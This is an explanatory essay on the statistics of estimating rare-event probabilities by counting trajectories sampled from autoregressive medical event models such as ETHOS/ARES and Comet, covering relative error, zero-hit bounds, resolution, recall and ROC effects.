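# Why Counting Sampled Futures Gives Poor Estimates of Rare-Event Probabilities

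## Forecasting an event by simulating many futures

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one element at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next element, given the sequence so far. A program draws one element at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. Language models write text this way. In recent years, researchers have trained models of the same design on hospital records, where the elements are diagnoses, test results, drugs and admissions instead of pieces of words. Continuing a patient's sequence simulates what may happen to the patient next.

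A forecaster can get a probability from such a model without training it further. The forecaster simulates many separate futures from one patient's history and reports the share in which the event happens. Each simulated future is a *trajectory*, K is the number of trajectories used for one forecast, and the reported share is the *counting estimate*. If 12 of 100 trajectories include an admission to intensive care, the forecast is 12%. This is a form of Monte Carlo estimation, which computes a quantity by averaging over random samples.

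A pool of 100 simulated trajectories may contain no examples of a rare event. Several researchers have concluded that models that sample trajectories forecast rare events badly. Their conclusion rests on separate claims about the arithmetic of sampling, the computation it requires, and the models themselves.

### The probability of one trajectory

Write x₁, …, x_L for the known history and x_{L+1}, …, x_{L+T} for a trajectory of T further events. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that the model generates exactly this trajectory:

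$$P(x_{L+1},\dots,x_{L+T}\mid x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_{L+t}\mid x_1,\dots,x_{L+t-1})$$

Each factor on the right is a *next-step probability*, the number the model computes for a possible next event before the program draws one. The factor for the fifth event depends on the real history and the four simulated events before it.

Suppose that at every step of a hospital patient's stay, the model gives probability 0.90 to another blood test, 0.09 to discharge and 0.01 to death. The trajectory "test, test, death" then has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081. The patient could also die after any other number of tests, including none. Adding the probabilities of all trajectories that end in death gives 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.10. The patient therefore has a 10% chance of dying before discharge, even though the chance of death at each step is only 1%.

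In a real model, the next-step probabilities change after every event, so the sum does not reduce to a simple series, and people estimate it by simulation.

### From a hospital record to a simulated timeline

The running example is ETHOS (Enhanced Transformer for Health Outcome Simulation), a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (Renc, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025) presented a risk calculator built on ETHOS, the Adaptive Risk Estimation System (ARES). Both papers use MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The version used for ARES covers almost 300,000 patients seen between 2008 and 2019.

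The first step is to rewrite each record as a sequence of *tokens*, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Each medical event takes between one and seven tokens. A laboratory result takes two, one for the name of the test and one for the decile of the value among all results on that test. A blood pressure reading takes three because it has two numbers. Diagnosis codes are split according to their hierarchy, so R41.82 (unspecified altered mental status) becomes one token for the R41 family and another for the 82. Procedure codes can take a token for each of their seven characters.

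One real timeline in the 2024 paper by Renc and colleagues starts with an arrival at the emergency department, followed by a token for a gap of two to six hours and then about twenty laboratory results. After another gap, the patient enters the hospital for observation, with altered mental status as the first diagnosis and type 2 diabetes listed later. The patient then transfers to another care unit, receives a few drugs, and is discharged. After the discharge, a token represents six months without events.

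Once the events are in order, the exact times are discarded, and only interval tokens record how much time passed between one event and the next. The first version of ETHOS had 13 of these tokens, and the version behind ARES has 19. Gaps under five minutes get no token, while gaps of more than a year become a row of six-month tokens (1.4 years becomes three of them). A program adds up the intervals to work out approximately when events occur in a simulated trajectory.

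The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For ARES, Renc and colleagues trained it on more than 321 million tokens, without labels marking which patients died or came back. To forecast, they give the trained model one patient's timeline up to the present, and it generates the tokens that follow one at a time.

The rule for stopping generation determines what the forecast means. The *horizon* is the period or number of steps within which the event must occur. For death in hospital, the 2024 procedure starts at the admission token and stops at the first discharge or death token, so the horizon is the end of the stay and a death after discharge does not count. For readmission within 30 days, generation starts at discharge and stops at a new admission, at death, or when the accumulated interval tokens exceed 30 days. Other tasks in the ARES work have short fixed horizons: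 death or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours of triage, and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours of leaving it.

Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026) put all of these cases into one formula in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* ("EHR" stands for electronic health record). Let T_O be the position in the trajectory at which the outcome token first appears, or infinity if it never does, and let T_E be the position at which the horizon runs out. The quantity to estimate is p, the probability that T_O < T_E in a trajectory generated by the model. The real-world probability of the event, r, may differ from p.

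### From simulated timelines to a risk

In the preprint of their ARES paper, Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025) define the probability of an event A just as the invented ward suggests, as a sum over every trajectory in which A happens:

$$p=\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in A}P(\mathbf{x})$$

This sum has too many terms to compute one by one. The ARES vocabulary has 4,495 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10³⁶ possible continuations of just ten tokens, and ten tokens may record only five laboratory results. Sampling avoids this problem because each trajectory appears in the pool roughly in proportion to its probability. If M of the K trajectories contain a death token before the horizon, the estimated risk of death is M/K. For example, three deaths in 100 simulated hospital stays give an estimated risk of 3%.

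The preprint shows that the estimate M/K is unbiased. Each trajectory counts as 1 if it contains the event and 0 if it does not. The average score over all possible draws is p, so the average of M/K is also p. As K grows without limit, M/K converges to p. Neither result establishes how far a single forecast from a modest number of trajectories is likely to be from p.

The 2024 paper used K = 20, which allows 21 possible estimates, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. Renc and colleagues judged that enough to draw the curves they used to score the model. For ARES, they generated at least 100 timelines for each task, which reduces the steps to one percentage point or less. They also discarded between 0.2% and 0.3% of the simulated timelines as ambiguous. For display, ARES sorts each risk into five levels, each 20 percentage points wide.

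Rarer events need finer steps. An event's *prevalence* is the share of a population in which it occurs within the horizon. Among the hospital stays in the ARES evaluation, prevalence was 1.85% for death, 9.01% for a prolonged stay, and 15.44% for admission to intensive care. A patient with ten times the average risk of death would still fall in the lowest of the five display levels.

### One pool, many questions

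The older way to forecast a medical event is to train a separate model for it on past patients whose outcomes are recorded. A hospital that wants to forecast thirty outcomes has to train thirty models, and each new outcome requires new labels and more training.

Users can choose what to ask after the trajectories have been simulated. The same 100 futures used to estimate the risk of death also contain admissions to intensive care, kidney injuries, cardiac arrests and discharge dates, and a program can answer questions about any of these by searching the futures again. Renc and colleagues point out that adding an outcome to ARES requires no retraining and very little computing once the timelines exist.

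The same simulated futures can be used to estimate the probability of a combined outcome with almost no extra work. The ARES evaluation included a composite outcome of death, intensive care or a prolonged stay. Its prevalence was 20.39%, well below the 26.3% sum of the three separate figures, because some patients had more than one of these outcomes. Three separate risk models would need an extra assumption about that overlap, but simulated trajectories already include it. A simulated patient who enters intensive care and then dies counts once, and a patient who dies on day 8 cannot also stay for ten days.

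Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, applied the idea on a much larger scale, training the Comet models from the records company Epic Systems on the records of 118 million patients. A doctor can use a single set of trajectories to answer questions that nobody specified in advance, including when an event is likely to happen and in what order several events will come. A doctor can also read individual trajectories to see what course of illness leads to the outcome. The largest Comet model matched or beat purpose-built models on most of the 78 tasks tested.

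ARES also did well on this kind of test. Its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.936, compared with 0.887 for a model built specifically for that task. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting half.) So the method is a serious one, and a replacement for counting would lose much of the method's value if it needed a fresh simulation for every outcome.

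### The argument against counting

Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026) argue in *EveryQuery* that counting simulated trajectories gives estimates of rare outcomes with "high variance and low sensitivity". For an event of probability p, the expected number of occurrences among K simulated trajectories, counting each trajectory at most once, is Kp, which may be very small even for large K. They propose instead a model that takes the question as an input and returns a probability without simulating anything.

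If each trajectory contains the event with probability p, then on average Kp of K trajectories contain it. For a patient whose modelled risk of death equals the ARES prevalence, 100 trajectories contain 1.85 deaths on average. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected count is 0.01, and about 99 out of 100 pools of 100 trajectories contain no case.

A good deal has to be true before this arithmetic counts against the models. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

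1. The forecast is a fraction of hits, meaning the number of trajectories that contain the event divided by K.
2. When the expected count Kp is small, the relative error of that fraction (its standard deviation divided by p) is large.
3. In practice nobody can raise K far enough to cure this.
4. The estimate therefore fails to pick out the people or situations at raised risk.
5. The model offers no better route to the number.

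The conclusion is that autoregressive models are poor instruments for forecasting rare events.

These premises call for different kinds of evidence. Calling the forecast a fraction of hits describes the procedure, and the size of its relative error follows from probability theory. Whether K can be made large enough depends on how much compute each trajectory takes and how rare the event is. The failure to pick out people at risk does not follow from the large error alone, because noisy estimates can still rank patients usefully. That claim also depends on the meaning of "sensitivity", which has a technical sense in medicine.

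Solo and colleagues make the first four claims in a single passage. The computation required limits how many timelines anyone can sample per patient, and the number of timelines limits how finely the estimate can vary, so patients with very different risks of a rare outcome end up between the same two lowest possible scores. Chandak and colleagues cite the Comet and ARES papers in support of their version, though Waxler and colleagues describe something closer to a trade-off. More simulations reduce the variance and make the possible estimates more finely spaced, but the computation required rises in proportion.

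Writers usually leave the fifth premise unstated. Chandak and colleagues write that autoregressive models estimate probabilities by counting, as if counting were part of the model and not something a forecaster does with its output, although elsewhere they briefly acknowledge that more advanced sampling methods improve efficiency. Without this premise, the other four show only that counting is a bad way to get a rare-event probability from a trained model, and the same model might yield a good estimate with another method. Solo and colleagues think it does, because standard counting makes too little use of the next-step probabilities. In the invented ward, for example, the 10% risk of death came directly from those probabilities, without simulating any patients. Matthew McDermott of Columbia University is an author of the Chandak, Solo and ARES papers.

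## The expected count and the error of the estimate

A simulated patient either has the event before the horizon or does not, and the result of one trajectory has no influence on the next. K trajectories therefore behave like K tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability p. The number of hits, M, has a binomial distribution:

$$P(M=m)=\binom{K}{m}p^{m}(1-p)^{K-m}$$

Any particular pattern of m hits and K − m misses has probability p^m(1 − p)^(K−m), and the binomial coefficient in front is the number of such patterns.

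The mean of M is Kp, and the counting estimate M/K is unbiased. For the variance, go back to scoring each trajectory 1 or 0. Squaring leaves both scores unchanged, so the average squared score is p, like the average score, and the variance of one score is p − p², or p(1 − p). The scores are independent, so their variances add up to Kp(1 − p). Dividing M by K divides this by K², and the variance of the counting estimate is

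$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{M}{K}\right)=\frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

*An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* (Biondini, 2015) derives this for simulations in general. *Efficient Variance-reduced Estimation from Generative EHR Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) states it for simulated patient timelines.

### Less variance, more relative error

Counting estimates of rare outcomes have low variance in absolute terms, although Chandak and colleagues attribute "high variance" to them. The variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and falls toward zero as the event gets rarer. By this measure, very rare events are among the easiest to forecast. With 100 trajectories, the standard deviation of the estimate is 5 percentage points for an event with an even chance, 3 points for an event with a 10% chance, and 0.1 points for an event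 with a chance of 1 in 10,000.

The trouble is that p falls faster than the standard deviation does. Dividing one by the other gives the relative error:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Kp}}$$

The relative variance of the estimate, (1 − p)/(Kp), is the square of its relative standard error, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Estimates of rare-event probabilities have high variance only in this relative sense.

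For a rare event, 1 − p is almost 1, so the relative error is close to 1/√(Kp), where Kp is the expected count. The relative error is about 50% for an expected count of 4, 20% for 25, and 10% for 100. An expected count of 100 gives nearly the same relative error whether it comes from ten thousand trajectories or ten million.

The chance of no hit at all is (1 − p)^K, which for small p is close to e^(−Kp). With K = 100, the figures are:

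| p | Expected count | Standard deviation of the estimate | Relative error | Chance of no hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.030 | 0.30 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0032 | 3.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0010 | 10 | 0.99 |

An absolute measure of error is also poorly suited to judging rare-event forecasts, because it can favor always answering zero over counting. The squared error of answering zero is p², while the average squared error of counting across K trajectories is p(1 − p)/K. Answering zero therefore has the lower error whenever p is below 1/(K + 1). With 100 trajectories, that covers every event rarer than 1 in 101.

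Decisions about rare events usually depend on ratios. Solo and colleagues give the example of chest or back pain that may come from an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing one dissection does as much harm as 3,000 unnecessary scans. A scan is then worth doing when the risk is above about 1 in 3,000, so a patient with a risk of 1 in 1,000 should have one, but a patient with a risk of 1 in 10,000 should not. Their risks differ by only 0.09 percentage points, less than a tenth of the smallest step that 100 trajectories allow. Both patients will most likely get an estimate of zero, and a single hit for either would raise that patient's estimate to 1%, thirty times the threshold.

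Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, faced this problem when they measured how often random inputs make a small language model produce a given token. They rejected squared error as their main measure because it barely registers the difference between two tiny probabilities. Their loss depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

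$$D(p,q)=\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

If the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and the estimate is 1 in 10,000, the ratio loss is 6.7. If the two values are swapped, the loss is 1.4. The squared error is 0.00000081 in both cases. The ratio loss has no finite value when the estimate is zero. Because many of the methods they tested often returned zero, Wu and Hilton had to fit a correction to the outputs before scoring them.

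### How many trajectories a given accuracy takes

To find the K that gives a chosen relative error ε, set the formula for the relative error equal to ε and solve:

$$K=\frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^{2}}$$

A relative error of 10% requires 100(1 − p)/p samples. This is a modest standard, because 10% is one standard deviation and about a third of estimates will miss by more. For a 95% chance of landing within 10% of p, the multiplier must be (1.96/0.1)², or about 384, instead of 100. *Efficiency of Estimating Functions of Means in Rare-Event Contexts* (Nakayama and Tuffin, 2023) gives this factor.

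| p | K for 50% relative error | K for 10% relative error | K for a 95% chance of being within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 900 | about 3,460 |
| 0.01 | 396 | 9,900 | about 38,000 |
| 0.001 | 3,996 | 99,900 | about 384,000 |
| 0.0001 | 39,996 | 999,900 | about 3,840,000 |

Each tenfold drop in p multiplies the required number by about ten. Halving the relative error multiplies it by four.

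To get ground-truth probabilities for comparison, Wu and Hilton ran each of their models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. This was feasible because the largest model had only four layers. The rarest tokens they studied had probabilities near 1 in a billion. Even 4.3 billion samples yield only about four hits for such a token, so its ground-truth probability has a relative error of almost 50%.

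*Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues) considers a family of problems in which the event becomes ever rarer. An estimator has *bounded relative error* if its standard deviation divided by p stays below some fixed limit as p goes to zero. The number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy then does not grow as the event becomes rarer. Counting lacks this property when K is fixed, because K must grow at least as fast as 1/p to keep the relative error bounded.

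Bounded relative error is hard to achieve. L'Ecuyer and colleagues note that in many queueing and finance problems, the best available methods have only a weaker property called logarithmic efficiency, which means the relative error may keep growing as p shrinks, but more slowly than any power of 1/p. Counting lacks this property too, because its relative error grows as the square root of 1/p.

Raising K is especially impractical when an event depends on a chain of unlikely steps. Each further step with a 1 in 10 chance multiplies the required K by ten. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) contains the more general result that counting cannot reach a fixed relative accuracy when the probability falls exponentially and the number of samples grows only polynomially.

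### Why an unbiased estimate can nearly always be wrong

When p = 0.001 and K = 100, the estimate is zero with probability 0.905, 1% with probability 0.091, and 2% or more with probability 0.005. The median estimate is therefore zero. The smallest estimate above zero is 1%, so no outcome gives the right answer of 0.1%, and any hit overstates the risk at least tenfold.

The estimate is still correct on average because rare large overestimates balance the frequent estimates of zero. Given at least one hit, the mean estimate is 1.05%, and 0.095 × 1.05% is 0.1%. Whenever Kp is below 1, every estimate is either zero or too high by a factor of at least 1/(Kp).

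A more direct way to judge an estimator is by how often its error exceeds a chosen fraction of p. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) uses this criterion. An estimate of zero always fails it, because the error is then p itself. As the expected count Kp goes to zero, the probability that the error exceeds any chosen fraction of p goes to 1. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* derives this result from the fact that the count must be a whole number.

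Unbiased estimates are still useful when a forecaster adds up many patients. Solo and colleagues simulated 100 timelines for each of 43,047 patients, about 4.3 million in all. Suppose an event has an average modelled probability of 1 in 10,000 across such a group. The pooled timelines will contain about 430 cases, and the relative error of the average risk will be under 5%. A hospital could therefore get a good estimate of the total number of cases the model predicts, even though each patient's own estimate is nearly worthless.

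### What zero hits establish

An estimate of zero does contain some information, because a high risk would probably have produced a hit. If a patient's modelled risk were 10%, the chance of seeing no hit in 100 trajectories would be about 1 in 38,000. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a run of no hits would have a chance of only 5%, and to treat that value as an upper bound with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^K = 0.05 gives

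$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/K}\approx\frac{3}{K}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The exact bound is 13.9% for K = 20, the number used in the first ETHOS paper, and 2.95% for K = 100.

The approximate version is well known in medicine as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported series of more than 30 keyhole operations without a death or complication. A surgeon with 100 such operations and no deaths can say that the risk of death is probably below 3%, which is much weaker than saying that patients do not die.

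The same limit applies to simulated patients. In the ARES evaluation, 1.85% of hospital stays ended in death. If none of a patient's 100 trajectories ends in death, the upper bound on the patient's modelled risk is 2.95%, so the forecaster cannot conclude that this risk is below average. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trajectories with no deaths.

The error bar that most software prints is worse than useless here. The standard 95% interval relies on a normal approximation and runs 1.96 estimated standard deviations to either side of the estimate:

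$$\frac{M}{K}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{(M/K)(1-M/K)}{K}}$$

With no hits, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. Rubino and Tuffin (2009), in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation*, warn about this case and its opposite, in which one lucky hit inflates both the estimate and its apparent variance. L'Ecuyer and colleagues say more generally that in rare-event work, the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the mean.

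Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated test scores for language models. With 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage is far lower for rare events. At p = 0.001 and K = 100, the interval contains p only when there are one, two or three hits, which happens about 9.5% of the time.

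Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements that avoid the false certainty of an interval with no width. One is the Wilson interval, which extends from zero to 3.7% when there are no hits in 100 samples. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the forecaster believed about p before seeing the data. Their prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

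However, neither gives a good point estimate for a rare event. After no hits in 100 trajectories, that flat prior gives a posterior mean of 1/102, or about 1%, which is about a hundred times too high if p is really 1 in 10,000. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, caution against choosing such priors or 95% upper bounds to be conservative, because the resulting numbers can distort later calculations. If a hospital used the 2.95% bound as the risk for each of 43,000 patients, it would prepare for almost 1,300 cases. At a true risk of 1 in 10,000, it should expect about four.

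Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that includes what is already known. Suppose the forecaster knows that the average modelled risk is 1 in 10,000 and gives this knowledge the same weight as one earlier hit in 10,000 trajectories. No hits in 100 new trajectories then lower the estimate to 1 in 10,100, and a single hit raises it to about 1 in 5,000. Raw counting would give 0 and 1 in 100, respectively. If patients differ more widely, the prior should carry less weight. With a prior equivalent to a tenth of a hit in 1,000 trajectories, which has the same average, a single hit in the 100 new trajectories raises the estimate to 1 in 1,000. These estimates are more sensible than the raw ones, but most of the information in them comes from the prior rather than from the 100 trajectories.

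### What autoregression adds

These formulas hold for any sampler, autoregressive or not, that draws independently and has the same chance of a hit each time. Rubino and Tuffin's examples of rare events include collisions between aircraft and particles penetrating a nuclear shield, and simulating either one directly produces the same error. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also call direct sampling highly inefficient for rare failures of language models.

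The error also does not depend on the length or complexity of a trajectory. For the same p and K, sampling futures of ten events gives as accurate an estimate as sampling futures of ten thousand. Biondini counts this among the main advantages of Monte Carlo methods, since many other ways of computing a complicated sum or integral get worse as the number of variables grows.

Software details can change p while the formulas still hold. Solo and colleagues found that the ETHOS code leaves dropout on during simulation. Dropout randomly disables parts of a neural network, and programmers normally use it only in training. With dropout on, p is an average over both these random changes and the events drawn, but the count is still binomial as long as each trajectory gets its own random changes.

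Each sample from an autoregressive model takes a lot of computation, and the steps of a trajectory have to run in order, although separate trajectories can run in parallel. The autoregressive model that Chandak and colleagues used for comparison has room for 768 simulated tokens after a full patient history. At p = 0.001, a relative error of 10% could therefore take up to 77 million next-step computations for one patient.

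Autoregression also rules out calculating p from a formula, which does work for Biondini's example of a rare event, getting at least 85 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. This event has a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹³, so one success is expected in about four trillion simulated runs. In 100,000 runs, none had more than 75 heads. The probability can be calculated exactly without simulation because all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely. It is a sum of only 16 terms, one for each number of heads from 85 to 100.

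That grouping works because each toss is independent of the tosses before it. In a simulated trajectory, next-step probabilities depend on earlier events, so two simulated patients with the same diagnoses in a different order can have different chances of dying at the next step. The trajectories therefore do not fall into a few groups whose members are equally likely.

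## What low sensitivity means

Chandak and colleagues write that counting has "low sensitivity" for rare outcomes, which could mean either of two things. The first is coarse *resolution*, the smallest step between two possible estimates, which is 1/K when counting K sampled futures. A thermometer marked only in whole degrees has this problem, since a small change in temperature may not change the reading. The second is low *recall*, the share of real cases that the forecast flags. A medical test has this problem if it misses people who have the disease.

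These defects can occur separately. A forecast in steps of five percentage points can flag every case if the model gives high probabilities to the cases and low ones to everyone else, while a forecast with a million possible values can miss most cases if the alarm threshold is too high. Chandak and colleagues are describing estimates of a probability, so they probably use "sensitivity" to mean resolution, but their experiments compare models by AUROC, which measures how well a forecast ranks patients.

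### Telling two low risks apart

Solo and colleagues give a test case for resolution in an appendix. An outcome has a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. One patient has exactly that risk, another has a risk of 1 in 1,000, and a forecaster simulates 100 trajectories for each. If M_low and M_high are their numbers of hits, the chance that the higher-risk patient gets the higher estimate is

$$P(M_{\text{high}}>M_{\text{low}})=\sum_{k=0}^{100}P(M_{\text{low}}=k)\,P(M_{\text{high}}>k)=0.0943$$

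Almost all of the sum comes from the k = 0 term, in which the lower-risk patient has no hits (probability 0.990) and the higher-risk patient has at least one (probability 0.095).

Counting ranks the higher-risk patient first in 9.43% of comparisons and the lower-risk patient first in less than 1%. In the other 89.7%, the patients tie, nearly always at zero. If ties count half, as they do in AUROC, the score for this pair is 0.0943 + 0.897/2, or about 0.54. Guessing would score 0.5 and the exact probabilities would score 1. The ranking is therefore barely better than chance, but when the two estimates differ, the higher-risk patient is ahead 91% of the time.

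The same calculation for other values of K gives:

| K | Higher-risk patient ahead | Tie | Lower-risk patient ahead | Score, ties counting half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 97.8% | 0.2% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 9.4% | 89.7% | 0.9% | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 59.6% | 36.7% | 3.7% | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 0.15% | 0.06% | 0.999 |

With 1,000 trajectories, the steps are as small as the higher patient's risk, but more than a third of comparisons still tie. Small steps are necessary for telling two risks apart, but they are not enough. For two patients with risks of 50% and 51%, 100 trajectories give a step of exactly one percentage point, but the standard deviation of each estimate is five points, so the patient at 51% gets the higher estimate only 53% of the time. The score for that pair is 0.56, about the same as for the two low risks. Hardly any decision depends on whether a risk is 50% or 51%,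 but a tenfold difference between low risks can decide whether a patient with chest pain needs a scan.

Coarse steps also make one patient's forecast harder to follow when a hospital updates it through the day. Solo and colleagues warn that the reported risk will move in jagged steps that clinicians cannot easily tell from real changes. Suppose a patient's modelled risk stays at 0.5% and the hospital simulates 100 new trajectories at every update. The display will show 0% in about 61 of 100 updates, 1% in about 30, and 2% or more in about nine.

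Weather forecasters face the same limit. They often use far fewer than 100 simulated futures, which they call the members of an *ensemble*. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) compares its results with a conventional ensemble of four members, whose probabilities can only be multiples of 25%. In its tests of ensemble size, adding members keeps making the probabilities of rare events sharper and more stable after average measures of skill have leveled off.

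### Flagging the patients who will have the event

For recall, the test case is an alarm. Suppose a hospital wants to flag every patient whose risk is at least 1%, and simulates 20 trajectories per patient. The lowest estimate above zero is 5%, so a single hit sets off the alarm. The chance of at least one hit is

$$P(M\ge 1)=1-(1-p)^K$$

This alarm should always go off for a patient with a modelled risk of 2%, but it does so only 33% of the time. It also goes off 9.5% of the time for a patient at 0.5%, when it never should. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% or raising it to 4% would not change these rates, because one hit would still be enough to trigger the alarm.

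To see the effect on recall, take an invented group of 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them with a risk of 2% and 9,000 with a risk of 0.5%, and suppose that the model's probabilities are correct. On average 65 patients will have the event, 20 from the smaller group and 45 from the larger. The alarm goes off when the estimate is 1% or more:

| Forecast | Patients flagged | Cases among them | Recall | Cases per 100 flagged |
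|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 1,000 | 20 | 31% | 2.0 |
| Counting, K = 20 | 1,191 | 11 | 17% | 0.9 |
| Counting, K = 100 | 4,415 | 35 | 54% | 0.8 |
| Counting, K = 1,000 | 1,278 | 21 | 33% | 1.7 |

With 20 trajectories, counting has low recall. It finds about half as many cases as the exact probabilities do, and it flags more patients. With 100 trajectories, its recall is higher than that of the exact probabilities, because one hit still sets off the alarm and each patient has five times as many chances to get one. But it also raises more than four times as many alarms, and the flagged patients are hardly more likely to have the event than the whole group, where the rate is 0.65 per 100. A small expected count therefore leads to fewer cases found per alarm, but it does not always lead to low recall.

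Recall can also be good for a disease that is rare in the population, because a patient's p may be far above the prevalence. Waxler and colleagues tested this with nine diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts and nine rheumatic diseases. They simulated 40 trajectories at several points in the year before each patient's diagnosis and flagged anyone with an estimated 18-month risk of at least 10%. For most diseases, the largest Comet model flagged more than half the patients by the last forecast before diagnosis, and more than a quarter weeks earlier. Some of those flags may reflect tests that doctors had already ordered because they suspected the disease.

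Counting works much better with 40 trajectories and an alarm threshold of 10% than with 20 trajectories and a threshold of 1%. If all 40 trajectories are usable, four hits set off the alarm, which then flags 97% of patients with a modelled risk of 20% and 14% of those with a modelled risk of 5%. Recall suffers most when the appropriate threshold for acting is near or below 1/K, where K is the number of trajectories.

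### The missing end of the ROC curve

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the share of non-cases flagged by mistake on the horizontal axis. Each point is one alarm threshold, and lowering the threshold moves along the curve from left to right.

Counting gives at most K + 1 points on the graph. The loosest rule that still separates patients is to flag everyone with at least one hit. The only looser rule is to flag every patient, which gives the top right corner. A straight line joins these two points, and moving along it is equivalent to randomly choosing which patients with no hits to flag.

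Suppose the one-hit rule flags a share a of the cases and a share b of the non-cases. If it is the only threshold, the area is

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

If every case had the risk of the higher-risk patient in Solo and colleagues' appendix, and every non-case had the risk of the lower-risk one, a would be 0.095, b would be 0.010, and the area would be 0.54, as before. The straight line would cover 99% of the graph's width. Stricter thresholds, such as two or three hits, would add almost nothing to the area because so few patients reach them.

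*On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events* (Ben Bouallègue and Richardson, 2021) gives a rule of thumb that the upper half of the curve is missing when the forecast is close to calibrated (its probabilities match real frequencies) and the event's prevalence is 1/K, where K is the number of trajectories. That prevalence is 5% for 20 trajectories and 1% for 100.

The effect appears in a year of daily rainfall forecasts from the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), checked against weather stations around the world. AUROC dropped for events that occurred less than about 3% of the time. When a smooth curve was fitted through the available points to fill in the missing part, the area rose slightly as events became rarer. The forecasts still contained information about heavy rain that counting members did not reveal. For events rarer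 than 1%, both areas were too uncertain for a firm conclusion.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the steps. They added a random disturbance to each of the 50 forecasts to represent local variation in rainfall, which raised AUROC for rain above 50 mm in a day by 4.5% over the original ensemble. Drawing two disturbances per forecast gave 100 members and increased the improvement to 7.9%. The extra draws came from the same 50 forecasts and the same formula, so they added no information about the weather, and the area under the fitted curve did not change.

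The ties can also hide which of two models is better. *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (2022) compares ways of adding local detail to rainfall forecasts. For an event with a frequency of 0.001, the established method ecPoint had the largest area under the curve. A generative neural network did better on the first part of the curve, where the thresholds are strictest, and would probably have had the largest area with an unlimited number of members.

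Results from medical models are harder to interpret. Chandak and colleagues sampled 20 trajectories per patient from their autoregressive comparison model. It ranked patients worse on rarer outcomes across 100 outpatient tasks at one medical center (the rank correlation between AUROC and prevalence was 0.45), but AUROC had no clear relationship with prevalence across 38 intensive care tasks in MIMIC-IV. EveryQuery, their model that makes predictions without simulating trajectories, ranked patients better on rarer outcomes in both datasets, so the rarer outcomes were not inherently harder to predict.

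This is consistent with the effect of ties, but the two models also differ in design and training, and neither is better on every task. For death within a year (prevalence 1.0%), EveryQuery had an AUROC of 0.921 and the counting model 0.855. For an emergency visit within 30 days (prevalence 2.5%), the counting model had the higher AUROC, 0.762 compared with 0.662, although its average expected count was only about 0.5.

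Waxler and colleagues used Comet to forecast first diagnoses of six conditions over two years, with 60 trajectories per patient. Each event occurred in between 0.3% and 1.3% of patients. The largest Comet model had a lower AUROC than the best purpose-built model on five of the six conditions, but a higher PR-AUC on all six. PR-AUC is the area under a curve of precision (the share of flagged patients who are real cases) against recall. It depends heavily on the patients with the highest scores, while AUROC gives equal weight to comparisons among patients with the lowest scores. For heart attack, Comet's AUROC was 0.801 against 0.852 for the best purpose-built model, but its PR-AUC was 0.092 against 0.063.

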